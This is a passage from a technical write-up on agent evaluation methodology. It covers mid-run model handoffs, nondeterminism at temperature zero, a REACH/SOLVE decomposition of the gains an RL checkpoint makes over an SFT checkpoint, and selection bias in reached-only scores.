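### Changed outcomes and failed predictions

Only five of the 358 swaps changed whether the task was solved, and none of the 359 controls did. In three cases, the larger model solved a task the smaller one had failed. In the other two, the smaller model took over from the larger one and failed the only task the larger model had solved in that set.

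These results are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence that swapping models changes which tasks get solved. If swapping had no effect, each changed outcome would be about equally likely to occur in a swap or a control. All five would then occur in swaps about 3% of the time, assuming they were independent. But they came from only three tasks, and treating each task as one event raises this figure to 12.5%. The evidence that swaps change what agents do is much stronger.

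Gonuguntla also tested a simple form of log replay, which used the result of the new model's own complete run on the same task to predict whether a swap would succeed. The predictions were right for 97% to 100% of swaps, but almost every run failed. Replay missed all three swaps that succeeded and wrongly predicted success for two others, so predicting failure every time would have been right in two more cases.

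The predicted code changes were also very different from the real ones, with an average similarity between 0.00 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prediction came from an earlier run of the same model, the similarity was 0.31 for the 4B model and 0.53 for the 14B model, so even a model's own log was a poor predictor of its next attempt.

Solve rates of 0% to 3% are too low to show how much log replay would distort a comparison of capable agents. The experiment used one benchmark and two small models from the same family, both quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save memory). The 4B model used FP8 quantization and the 14B model used AWQ, so swapping models also changed the quantization method. Gonuguntla describes the study as a pilot and does not claim to have shown that replay ranks routers in the wrong order.

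### Handoffs between stronger models

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tests handoffs between models that solve most of their tasks. The experiments used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. One model started and the other took over at one of seven points in the first half of a typical run. The second model always kept the first one's edited files. In one version it also received the full history, and in another only the task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it.

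The table shows average success over the seven points. For each handoff, the single-model figures come from the same tasks, which are the ones the first model was still working on at the switch.

| Handoff | First model alone | Second model alone | Handoff with history | Handoff without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
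| Opus to Haiku | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

A replay evaluator who used the second model's own runs to predict the result of a switch to the stronger model would have overestimated it by 10 points for Claude and 16 points for GPT. For a switch to the weaker model, the evaluator would have underestimated the result by 11 points for Claude and 17 points for GPT. Replay would therefore overstate the value of late help from a strong model and understate the value of an early start by one.

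Removing the weaker model's history raised the stronger model's score by 3 points for Claude and 12 for GPT. Removing the stronger model's history lowered the weaker model's score by about 5 points in both families. The edited files were the same with and without the history, so the history itself had an effect. A strong model may follow a weak one's wrong ideas, while a weak model can use a strong one's analysis of the problem.

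Ganz and colleagues did not test what happens when a model continues from its own files without its own history. A strong model might also benefit from a fresh look at its own work. The results therefore show that the inherited history matters, but not how much of the effect comes from another model having written it. They also ran each configuration only once per task.

How much a weaker model's history hurts also depends on the task. When Sol took over from Luna with the full history, it closed 96% of the gap between them on 200 questions that required web searches, but 36% on the coding tasks. Luna's search results probably remained useful to Sol even if Luna would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

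### Noise at temperature zero

Gonuguntla's controls often departed from the original run, even though both models ran at temperature 0. A model at temperature 0 always chooses the most probable next token, so the same input should produce the same output. The 4B model's controls departed from the original run in 95.5% of early forks and 90.1% of late ones, as did about half of the 14B model's controls.

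The usual cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model had to choose between "know" and "have" as the next word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the most probable word changed, and everything after it could change too.

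The order of additions often depends on the other requests a server handles at the same time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches and may calculate differently for different batch sizes. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users normally cannot control which requests share a batch with theirs.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 12 combinations of graphics-card type, number of cards and batch size. Results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems. With a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, even though the model always chose the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same in all 12. Higher precision can therefore make a comparison more repeatable,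 but it needs more memory and computing time.

The effect on whole agent runs can also be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with different software and temperature settings, running each configuration ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then continued with "search" in one run and "check" in the other, which led to different first commands, and only one of the runs solved the task.

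Temperature 0 can also change the agent's average performance. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same software. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce noise may therefore measure a weaker policy than the one people use, and the results may still be noisy.

### Why a fork needs a same-model control

Without controls, an evaluator would attribute all the differences after a fork to the new model. The edit distance was 0.94 in early swaps from the 4B to the 14B model, but 0.67 even when the 4B model continued its own run.

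Suppose an evaluator collects tasks that one model has failed and lets another model continue from the middle of those runs. Some of the new runs will succeed, but the first model might also have succeeded if given another chance. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. So of the tasks it failed on one attempt, it solved about 28% in at least one of four more. Those attempts began from scratch, and success could be more or less likely when continuing from the middle of a failed run, but the calculation shows how easily a later success can happen by chance.

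A control with only the original model may not be enough when one model is noisier than the other. Gonuguntla considers the swaps from the 14B to the 4B model the cleanest evidence because the 14B model's controls stayed close to the original runs. But the noisier 4B model continued the runs in these swaps, so its noise may account for part of the 0.66 difference. The 4B model's own early controls had an edit distance of 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the early swaps to it. This rough comparison suggests that changing the model had an effect of about 0.22. A better test would have each model continue several times from every fork to show how much each varies on its own.

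Repeated runs matter just as much when comparing final scores. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs of the full benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Their calculation assumes typical noise, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint differ by two points after one run each, they may therefore be equally good.

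### Nine models finishing each other's conversations

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested a simpler kind of handoff with many more models. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and then either the same model or another wrote the last. They tested all 81 ordered pairs on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

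For each pair, they compared the second model's score with its score when it had written the whole conversation:

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=J(A,B)-J(B,B),$$

where $J(A,B)$ is the average score when $A$ writes the earlier replies and $B$ writes the last. A positive value means that $B$ does better with $A$'s replies in its history than with its own.

In Multi-IF, a user adds instructions, such as a required word or format, over three turns, and a conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them. Changing which model wrote the earlier replies changed the success rate by about −8 to +13 percentage points. GPT-5-nano succeeded in 33.3% of conversations on its own and in 46.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 42.9% to 35.4% when it took over from GPT-5-nano. The larger effects are about as big as the difference between two models of different sizes.

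In CoQA, the models answer ten questions about a passage, and the score measures how many words the last answer shares with a reference answer. The effects were smaller, from −4.5 to +4.2 points. The passage stayed in the input, so missing information cannot explain them. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes relies on earlier answers instead of checking the passage again, for example to work out who "she" refers to.

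CoQA gives a clearer measure of how the history affects the final reply, because only that reply is scored. In Multi-IF, the score also depends on how well the first model met the earlier instructions, so some of GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain may come from Sonnet's earlier replies. Across the two benchmarks, 34 of the 144 handoffs between different models had significant effects at the 95% level, while chance alone would produce about seven.

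Khraishi and colleagues then tested whether these effects could be predicted from one number for each model in each role. They fitted

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=m+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\epsilon_{A,B}.$$

Here $m$ is the average effect. The prefix influence $\alpha_A$ measures how much $A$'s replies help or harm whichever model comes next, and the suffix susceptibility $\beta_B$ measures how much $B$ gains or loses from other models' replies in general. The remainder, $\epsilon_{A,B}$, is specific to the pair. On pairs left out of the fitting, the fitted model explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. On Multi-IF, for example, it predicted a 10-point gain when GPT-5-nano continued from Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, and the actual gain was 6.

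The remainder $\epsilon_{A,B}$ corresponds to the interaction in the two-room example, and it was fairly small. But the second model wrote only one reply, so differences had little chance to grow. If an agent took over with dozens of steps left, the result might depend much more on which two models were paired.

Suffix susceptibility needs careful interpretation because every effect for a given $B$ subtracts the same baseline, $J(B,B)$. If that baseline is low, either by chance or because $B$ usually writes poor early replies, $B$ will appear to benefit from every other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on Multi-IF after each of the eight other models than after itself. This could reflect an unusual ability to use other models' replies, weak early replies of its own, or bad luck in the baseline. Repeating the baseline would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Prefix influence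 was more consistent across the two benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.6 compared with 0.2 for susceptibility.

### An inherited history is a shift too

A model that continues from a perfectly restored environment also receives a history containing another model's commands, reasoning and mistakes. It would not have reached this state itself, so it faces a distribution shift even if the environment is exactly as it would have left it.

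A fork still measures a well-defined quantity, the continuation value of the new model at a state that another model produced. A company that plans to switch models during a task needs this value. But the new model can score low without being bad at the remaining work. Suppose an SFT checkpoint puts raw beef in a kitchen cabinet, and an RL checkpoint then takes over with that action in its history. If the RL checkpoint fails, it may be poor at recovering from the mistake, or it may have continued the SFT checkpoint's plan. Running it from the same kitchen with and without the history would help separate these explanations, although removing the history can also remove information it needs.

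The shift may be smaller when the two models are closely related, such as an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint trained from it. On CoQA, handoffs among the three GPT-5 models changed scores by at most 1.3 points. But on Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano scored about 10 points higher when it continued from the history of either larger GPT-5 model, so the history can still affect scores when both models are from the same family. An evaluator who uses forks to compare an SFT checkpoint with an RL checkpoint therefore has to measure this effect for those two checkpoints.

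## Separating how often a checkpoint reaches a good state from how well it finishes

Endpoint scores alone can't show how much of an RL checkpoint's gain over an SFT checkpoint comes from reaching better states and how much comes from finishing better. That also requires each checkpoint's success rate from states the other reached. In September 2026, Liu and Qian measured both rates with a method they call checkpoint handoff. One checkpoint, the reacher, works on a task up to a certain point. The solver, which may be the same checkpoint or the other one, then continues from a copy of that state. The RL checkpoint did better in both roles, but how much of its gain came from each depends on where the handoff takes place and which role the calculation switches first.

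### How a handoff works

The main experiment used ALFWorld and two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) had trained the first checkpoint on demonstrations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce the second.

Liu and Qian hand over at a fixed distance from success rather than after a fixed number of actions. After a fixed number of actions, one reacher might be a single action from success and the other ten, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. The distance $\ell(s)$ is the smallest number of valid actions that completes the task from state $s$. The frontier is the set of states with $\ell(s)=2$ and enough budget left for those two actions. In the kitchen example, the successful run took seven actions, so it reached the frontier after the fifth. By then the beef was hot, and the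 agent only had to go to the table and put it down.

The procedure is as follows:

1. The reacher starts the task and takes up to 48 actions.
2. After each action, a program checks whether the state is on the frontier. It tries every available action and, after each of those, every available second action. The state qualifies if no single action completes the task but at least one pair does.
3. The handoff happens at the first qualifying state. If the reacher never gets to one, the run counts as a failure whichever solver was due to take over.
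4. For each solver, the software resets the task and repeats the reacher's commands. It then checks that the observation, the available actions and the prompt match the recording.
5. Each solver takes up to two actions from its own copy. The prompt does not say which checkpoint was the reacher, and both solvers use the same random seeds.
6. The simulator reports whether the task is done.

Liu and Qian used 30 tasks, five from each of ALFWorld's six task types, all set in rooms that did not occur in training. Each checkpoint acted as reacher four times per task, for 120 runs per checkpoint.

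One action reduces the distance to success by at most one, so any successful run that starts more than two actions away must pass through the frontier, the set of states two actions from success. The share of runs that reach the frontier is therefore an upper limit on the reacher's success rate, however good the solver is.

### REACH, SOLVE and their product

REACH, written $A_W$, is the probability that reacher $W$ arrives at the frontier. SOLVE, written $C_{W,R}$, is the share of those arrivals that solver $R$ turns into success. Let $q_W(s)$ be how often $W$'s arrivals are in state $s$. Since a run that never arrives has no chance of success, the success rate of the combination is

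$$J(W,R)=(1-A_W)\times0+A_W\sum_s q_W(s)\,V^R(s)=A_W\,C_{W,R}.$$

REACH depends only on the reacher. SOLVE depends on both checkpoints, because the reacher determines which states the solver starts from. A fair comparison of solvers therefore keeps the reacher fixed. The results in the unfamiliar rooms were:

| Reacher | REACH | SOLVE, SFT solver | SOLVE, RL solver | Success, SFT solver | Success, RL solver |
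|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.3% | 43.8% | 93.8% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| RL | 82.5% | 58.6% | 96.0% | 48.3% | 79.2% |

When the RL checkpoint reaches and the SFT checkpoint finishes, for example, the success rate is $0.825\times0.586=48.3\%$.

The RL checkpoint reached the frontier about six times as often as the SFT checkpoint (99 states versus 16), and it was also better at finishing from there. When both were tested from all 115 states, the SFT checkpoint completed 56.5% and the RL checkpoint 95.7%, a difference of 39.1 points (95% confidence interval 29.8 to 48.4). The RL checkpoint completed every state that the SFT checkpoint completed, plus 45 more.

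The RL checkpoint outperformed the SFT checkpoint when both started from the same states, so its advantage does not come only from producing easier states. It led by 50.0 points on states the SFT checkpoint had produced and by 37.4 points on states it had produced itself, though 16 states are too few to tell which lead is larger.

The SFT solver did worse than the RL solver at both actions. Its first action left the task one action from success in 72.2% of states, compared with 97.4% for the RL solver. When the first action achieved this, the SFT solver finished the task in 78.3% of cases and the RL solver in 98.2%.

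Liu and Qian repeated the experiment on 30 tasks in rooms that also occur in training. REACH was almost the same as before, at 15.8% for the SFT checkpoint and 81.7% for the RL checkpoint. SOLVE changed more. The SFT solver completed 49.6% of the 117 frontier states and the RL solver 76.1%, and this time the SFT solver completed ten states that the RL solver did not. Oddly, the RL solver did worse in familiar rooms than in new ones. This may be due to the choice of tasks, since each experiment had only 30.

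### Two ways to divide the gain

With the RL checkpoint in both roles, 95 of 120 runs succeeded, compared with 7 of 120 with the SFT checkpoint in both. The gain is 73.3 points, or 73.4 if one subtracts the rounded rates. As in the two-room example, the parts of this gain depend on which role changes hands first:

| Order | Due to reaching | Due to finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the solver, then the reacher | 79.2 − 12.5 = 66.7 points | 12.5 − 5.8 = 6.7 points |
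| Replace the reacher, then the solver | 48.3 − 5.8 = 42.5 points | 79.2 − 48.3 = 30.8 points |

Reaching a good state accounts for most of the gain in either order, 91% in one and 58% in the other. The contribution from finishing is much less certain. Giving the SFT checkpoint the RL checkpoint's finishing ability would raise its score by 6.7 points, while taking that ability away from the RL checkpoint would lower its score by 30.8.

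The difference between these two figures is the interaction of 24.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.3 to 35.0. To see where it comes from, write $\delta_W=C_{W,\mathrm{RL}}-C_{W,\mathrm{SFT}}$ for the RL solver's lead on the states that $W$ produces. Then

$$I=A_{\mathrm{RL}}\,\delta_{\mathrm{RL}}-A_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}=(A_{\mathrm{RL}}-A_{\mathrm{SFT}})\,\delta_{\mathrm{RL}}+A_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,(\delta_{\mathrm{RL}}-\delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}).$$

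The arrival term is 25.9 points because a better solver can only help in runs that reach the frontier, and the RL reacher gets there far more often. The term for the states is −1.7 points, so the RL checkpoint did not produce states that particularly suited its own way of finishing.

The split this formula gives also depends on which $\delta$ weights the difference in arrival. Using $\delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ instead gives 34.6 points for arrival and −10.4 for the states. The conclusion is the same, since arrival accounts for more than the whole interaction in both versions. An analysis of only the runs that arrived would miss the effect of arrival.

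### Predicting the interaction from separate measurements

If the RL solver's lead does not depend on who produced the state, the interaction is simply the difference in REACH multiplied by the difference in SOLVE. Liu and Qian tested whether this holds when the SOLVE rates come from another set of states. They took 120 states that were two actions from success in tasks set in familiar rooms, measured both solvers on them, and combined the results with the REACH rates from the unfamiliar rooms. For task types $k$ that each make up a share $p_k$ of the tasks, the prediction is

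$$\hat I=\sum_k p_k\left[A_{\mathrm{RL}}(k)-A_{\mathrm{SFT}}(k)\right]\left[C_{\mathrm{RL}}(k)-C_{\mathrm{SFT}}(k)\right].$$

The table gives the RL checkpoint's lead in each component and the resulting interaction, all in percentage points:

| Task type | REACH lead | SOLVE lead, other states | Predicted interaction | Observed interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at an object under a light | 60 | 25 | 15.0 | 40.0 |
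| Put an object somewhere | 35 | 15 | 5.2 | −5.0 |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | 60 | 80 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 100 | 20 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 85 | 20 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 75 | 25 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Average | 69.2 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 24.2 |

The average prediction was 3.5 points too low, with a 95% confidence interval of −7.2 to 14.2 for the error. Predictions for single task types missed by 11 points on average, but in both directions, so the errors largely cancelled. The largest error was for looking at an object under a light, where the RL solver led by 25 points on the other states but by 70 on the states the two reachers produced. Large errors are not surprising, because each sample had only five tasks of each type.

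Breaking the prediction down by task type did not improve it overall either. Multiplying the two average leads gives $0.692\times0.308=21.3$ points, slightly closer to the observed 24.2 than the task-type prediction. The REACH rates also came from the same runs as the observed interaction, so only the SOLVE half of the prediction was new. The test is reasonable evidence that the RL checkpoint's average lead in finishing carries over to other rooms, but it does not show that an evaluator could predict the interaction for a particular kind of task.

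### Travel planning with three sizes of model

Liu and Qian also tested three pairs of checkpoints on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent uses six tools to search a local database for flights, accommodation and similar information, then writes an itinerary. The agent succeeds only if the itinerary meets all the user's requirements, such as the budget, and follows every common-sense rule, such as not inventing a hotel. The checkpoints have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and come from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

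The experimenters did not verify how far states were from success in this experiment, so it has no frontier and no separate REACH and SOLVE rates. Each reacher completed a run of at most 60 model calls, and the solver took over from the point just before the final call. The solver received the whole record up to that point, including the reacher's reasoning and search results. It could make up to four model calls, enough for a few more searches before it wrote the plan. Another language model then converted the plan into the format that the grader needs.

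The table gives success on the same 180 tasks for every combination, with the reacher named first:

| Model size | SFT, SFT | SFT, RL | RL, SFT | RL, RL | Interaction, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% | 17.8 (9.4 to 26.1) |
| 3B | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% | 14.4 (6.1 to 22.8) |
| 7B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% | 10.6 (0.6 to 20.6) |

The interaction was positive at every size, as it was in both ALFWorld experiments. But reaching was not always the larger part of the gain:

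| Model size | Total gain | Reacher replaced first: reaching + finishing | Solver replaced first: reaching + finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 27.8 points | 1.7 + 26.1 | 19.4 + 8.3 |
| 3B | 36.7 points | 10.0 + 26.7 | 24.4 + 12.2 |
| 7B | 38.9 points | 18.9 + 20.0 | 29.4 + 9.4 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, reaching a good state accounts for 6% of the gain in the order that measures it with the SFT solver, and 70% in the order that measures it with the RL solver. The SFT solver gained almost nothing from the RL checkpoint's record, perhaps because it rarely wrote a valid plan whatever information it had. The RL solver made good use of the same record. Reporting only one order would be misleading here.

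The larger SFT solvers benefited more from the RL checkpoint's record, and the interaction shrank as model size increased. But the three confidence intervals overlap, and the one for the largest model nearly includes zero, so Liu and Qian report the decline without claiming a trend.

When the same checkpoint fills both roles, the handoff should change little, and the scores are close to ordinary ones. On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test tasks, Wu and colleagues report success rates of 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7% for the three SFT checkpoints, and 34.9%, 49.9% and 62.8% for the best RL version of each size. The checkpoint that scored 62.8% was trained with a reward that gives partial credit for each requirement met. The model card for the 7B checkpoint, *Agent STAR RL 7B*, lists the same reward.

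The appendix also reports a smaller TravelPlanner interaction of 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 12.8). Liu and Qian call it the "fixed-handoff" interaction but do not define the term or give the model size. The estimate comes from 720 scored results, which matches one model size, 180 tasks and four combinations. The name suggests that the handoff came after a set number of steps instead of just before the final call. If so, the size of the interaction depends on where the handoff occurs.

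They report the figure to show that the interaction was still positive after they repeated two requests from that run. The model that converts plans for the grader had returned empty replies to both. The estimate supports the direction of the main result, but they don't define it, so it can't be compared with the other three.

### What a handoff two actions from success puts into each part

A state that is two actions from success leaves the solver very little to do. In the kitchen example, REACH includes finding the beef, taking it to the microwave and heating it, while SOLVE covers only walking to the table and putting the beef down. An SFT checkpoint that could not work the microwave would have a low REACH rate, although most people would call this a failure to act well in a good state. Reaching therefore dominates in ALFWorld partly because of the choice of frontier.

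Liu and Qian chose two actions because a solver needs at least two to act, read the result and act again. Longer finishes are also much harder to verify exhaustively. For the 115 states, the program tried 3,227 first actions and 89,511 second actions, or about 28 and 780 per state. With 28 choices at each step, a four-action finish would mean about 600,000 sequences per state. A planning program with access to the simulator's internal state could probably check more distant states with less computation. The experiments include only one handoff distance. Testing several would show how credit moves from REACH to SOLVE as the solver takes over more of the task.

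The two-action budget also makes SOLVE stricter than its name suggests, because a solver that needs both actions to finish will fail if it wastes one. In one example, the agent already holds a pencil and has to put it on a shelf. The SFT solver's reasoning includes the right plan, to "head straight to the nearest shelf", but it uses its first action to look around the room and its second to go to a shelf, which leaves none for putting the pencil down. The RL solver goes to a shelf and puts the pencil there. In an ordinary run, the SFT checkpoint would usually have had actions to spare and might well have finished.

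For this reason, the 5.8% (SFT) and 79.2% (RL) in ALFWorld are not the checkpoints' ordinary success rates over complete 50-action runs. The ordinary rates can be no higher than the REACH rates of 13.3% and 82.5%, and if extra actions do no harm, they are no lower than 5.8% and 79.2%. The RL checkpoint's ordinary lead would then be roughly 66 to 77 points. If the SFT solver finished every frontier state when given enough time, almost all of this lead would come from reaching. The RL solver is better at finishing without a wasted action, but the experiment did not measure how much of that advantage would remain with a normal budget.

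### Loops and larger budgets

The immediate cause of the SFT checkpoint's low REACH rate is that the agent gets stuck repeating actions that do not change the state. In the unfamiliar rooms, 104 of its 120 runs never got to the frontier, and an automatic audit classed 102 of these as loops of this kind. The other two missed a required step. In the failed runs, the SFT checkpoint repeated its previous action 66.7% of the time, and half of these runs contained no more than four different actions.

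The RL checkpoint also looped in 18 of its 21 runs that did not arrive. That is 86% of its failures, compared with 98% for the other checkpoint, and the difference could be due to chance. The main change with RL was that far fewer runs got stuck.

More time does not help an agent that is stuck. Using the runs in familiar rooms, Liu and Qian counted how many had arrived at the frontier within 8, 16 and 48 actions:

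| Actions allowed | SFT checkpoint | RL checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| 48 | 15.8% | 81.7% |

The RL checkpoint arrived more often with 8 actions than the SFT checkpoint did with 48, by 31.7 points (95% confidence interval 19.2 to 44.2). Six times as many actions raised the SFT checkpoint's arrival rate by only five points, so speed alone does not explain the RL checkpoint's lead in REACH. Liu and Qian did this analysis after the experiment, and only for the familiar rooms.

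The loops also limit what the REACH gap shows about what each checkpoint has learned. An SFT checkpoint may have learned where to look for a pencil and still fail because it issues the same command 40 times. If so, a harness that refused repeated commands might raise its REACH rate considerably without any training. Liu and Qian leave this possibility open because they restrict their claim to the checkpoints as they ran them and exclude extra sampling, search and replanning. Rerunning the handoffs with such a harness would show how much of the gap is due to loops.

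The prompts may also have contributed to the loops. Xia and colleagues trained both checkpoints to use a library of skills, which are short pieces of advice that their software adds to the prompt. One skill is to try something different if the last three to five actions have changed nothing. Liu and Qian do not say whether their prompts included these skills. If they did not, both checkpoints were tested without advice they had been trained to use, and this may have hurt the SFT checkpoint more.

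### The reacher's history

A solver takes over the reacher's history as well as its kitchen. In handoffs between other models, the history alone could change the result. Both solvers read the same history, so the difference in their results is due to the solver. But the history might suit one solver better, for example because it resembles that solver's own runs.

The ALFWorld results give some evidence against unfamiliar histories as the main explanation. If they were the SFT solver's main problem, the RL solver should lose its lead when it takes over from the SFT checkpoint, because the history is then unfamiliar to the RL solver instead. On those states, the RL solver still led by 50 points in unfamiliar rooms and 26 points in familiar ones, though these figures come from only 16 and 19 states. The SFT solver also did no better on states it had produced itself.

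The two benchmarks differ in how much of the reacher's own writing the solver sees. In ALFWorld, the agent picks commands from a list, so two checkpoints that take the same actions leave the same text. Xia and colleagues' published prompt template includes the agent's recent commands and observations but not its earlier reasoning. Liu and Qian do not say whether they used this template, but they define the visible history as observations and actions.

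In TravelPlanner, the solver reads everything the reacher wrote before its final call, and that text may already contain most of a plan. An SFT solver that does well after an RL reacher may therefore be copying the reacher's draft rather than making good use of the information the reacher found. The part of the gain credited to reaching would then include some of the planning. Giving the solver only the search results would show how much it depends on the reacher's reasoning.

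### The checkpoints and the environments

Wu and colleagues did not intend any of the four SFT checkpoints to be a finished agent. They limited SFT to 1,198 demonstrations so that the model would learn the task format but still have room to explore during RL. The RL stage then involved about 40,000 attempts, from five passes over 1,000 tasks with eight attempts per task on each pass.

Xia and colleagues also used SFT to prepare a model for RL, but do not report how well it performed after SFT. Before any training, the original Qwen model completed 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks. The tests differed, but this is slightly more than the SFT checkpoint could have achieved in the handoff experiment, where it reached the frontier in 13.3% of runs. SFT was still valuable preparation, since the success rate after RL was 89.9% with SFT and 65.2% without it.

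The handoff results therefore show what RL added to four checkpoints for which SFT was only preparation for RL. A developer who put the same effort into SFT, by adding more demonstrations or demonstrations of escaping a loop, might find a smaller difference in REACH.

All eight checkpoints also belong to the Qwen family and have at most 7 billion parameters. Liu and Qian point out that the checkpoints come from two independent training projects, but accept that unrelated models may not show the same pattern. Much larger models may rarely get stuck in loops, in which case better finishing could account for more of the gain.

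The method also requires exact copies of a state, which many real environments can't provide. ALFWorld returns to the same state when the software repeats the same commands, and TravelPlanner searches a database that never changes. On a live website, prices and seat availability can change between the two copies, and an evaluator can't return an agent to the state before it paid for a ticket. Liu and Qian limit their claims for the method to environments that they can replay. To test an agent on a website, an evaluator would need a simulated site or a virtual machine whose full state can be saved, and the results would apply to the real site only as far as the substitute resembles it.

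The paper is from September 2026, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment yet. Because the checkpoints and Liu and Qian's code are public, other researchers would not need to train a new model to test a different frontier, a larger solver budget or a harness that blocks loops.

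## Why leaving out some episodes changes the comparison

A handoff needs an environment that the evaluator can restore exactly. An evaluator who has only the logs of two agents can instead keep the episodes in which each agent reached a given stage, such as the payment page in a booking task, and count how many of those it finished. This excludes failures to reach the stage, but it doesn't separate finishing from reaching, because each agent's own actions determine which of its episodes are kept. An agent can therefore score lower because it gets further on hard tasks.

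### A better agent with a lower score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and two agents attempt each task once. The weak agent reaches the stage on 50 easy tasks and no hard ones, and finishes 90% of those 50. The strong agent reaches the stage on all 200 tasks and finishes 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: reached, finished | 50, 45 | 100, 95 |
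| Hard tasks: reached, finished | 0, 0 | 100, 60 |
| Finished, as a share of tasks reached | 90% | 77.5% |
| Finished, as a share of all tasks | 22.5% | 77.5% |

The strong agent reaches the stage more often on both kinds of task and finishes a larger share of the easy ones, yet it is 12.5 points behind when only reached episodes count. The logs contain no finishing rate for the weak agent on hard tasks, because it never reached the stage on any of them.

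To see why, let $p_k$ be the share of tasks of type $k$, $A_W(k)$ the probability that agent $W$ reaches the stage on them, and $C_W(k)$ the share of those arrivals that it finishes. The reached-only score is

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k\,A_W(k)\,C_W(k)}{\sum_k p_k\,A_W(k)}.$$

The score divides each agent's endpoint success rate by its own arrival rate, which is 25% for the weak agent and 100% for the strong one. This leaves the weak agent's 150 failures to arrive out of the comparison.

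The reached-only score can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose further training lets the weak agent reach the stage on 50 hard tasks and finish 40% of them, while its results on easy tasks stay the same. It now completes 65 tasks instead of 45, but its reached-only score drops from 90% to 65%, so a developer who chose checkpoints by this score would reject the better one.

### Selection on something the agent influences

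Epidemiologists call this problem selection bias. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) trace its many forms to one structure. The analysis includes only cases with a particular value of some variable, and that variable is affected by both the treatment (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it).

In the example, the common effect is whether an episode reaches the stage, which depends on both the agent and the task's difficulty. Difficulty also affects whether the agent finishes. Both agents start the same tasks, so agent and difficulty are unrelated across all started episodes. They become related when only the episodes that reach the stage are counted, because the weak agent's tasks are then all easy, while half of the strong agent's are hard.

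Hernán and colleagues describe a study of HIV patients in which the same thing happens. Suppose a treatment has no effect on who develops AIDS, but its side effects make some patients drop out. Patients with badly weakened immune systems also tend to drop out because they are too ill to attend. Patients with both problems are especially likely to leave, so the treated patients who remain are healthier on average than the untreated ones, and the ineffective treatment appears to prevent AIDS.

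Hernán and colleagues point out that random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the selection happens after the assignment. For the same reason, giving two agents identical tasks doesn't prevent it when we compare only the episodes that reach a certain stage. More runs would reduce differences that arise by chance, but the weak agent would still reach that stage only on easy tasks.

A handoff can safely compare solvers on reached states because the selection happens before the solvers take over. Similarly, volunteers for a medical trial are not typical patients, but this does not bias the comparison between groups if researchers assign treatments only after people have agreed to take part. In a handoff, both solvers continue from copies of the state the reacher arrived at, so leaving out the runs that never arrived favours neither solver. The result applies only to the states that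 were reached.

Evaluators can apply the same test to routine exclusions. Dropping a task because its grader is broken removes it for both agents. Dropping runs that hit a time limit is riskier, because it removes more runs from the slower agent and probably more of its hard tasks.

### Keeping only tasks that both agents reach

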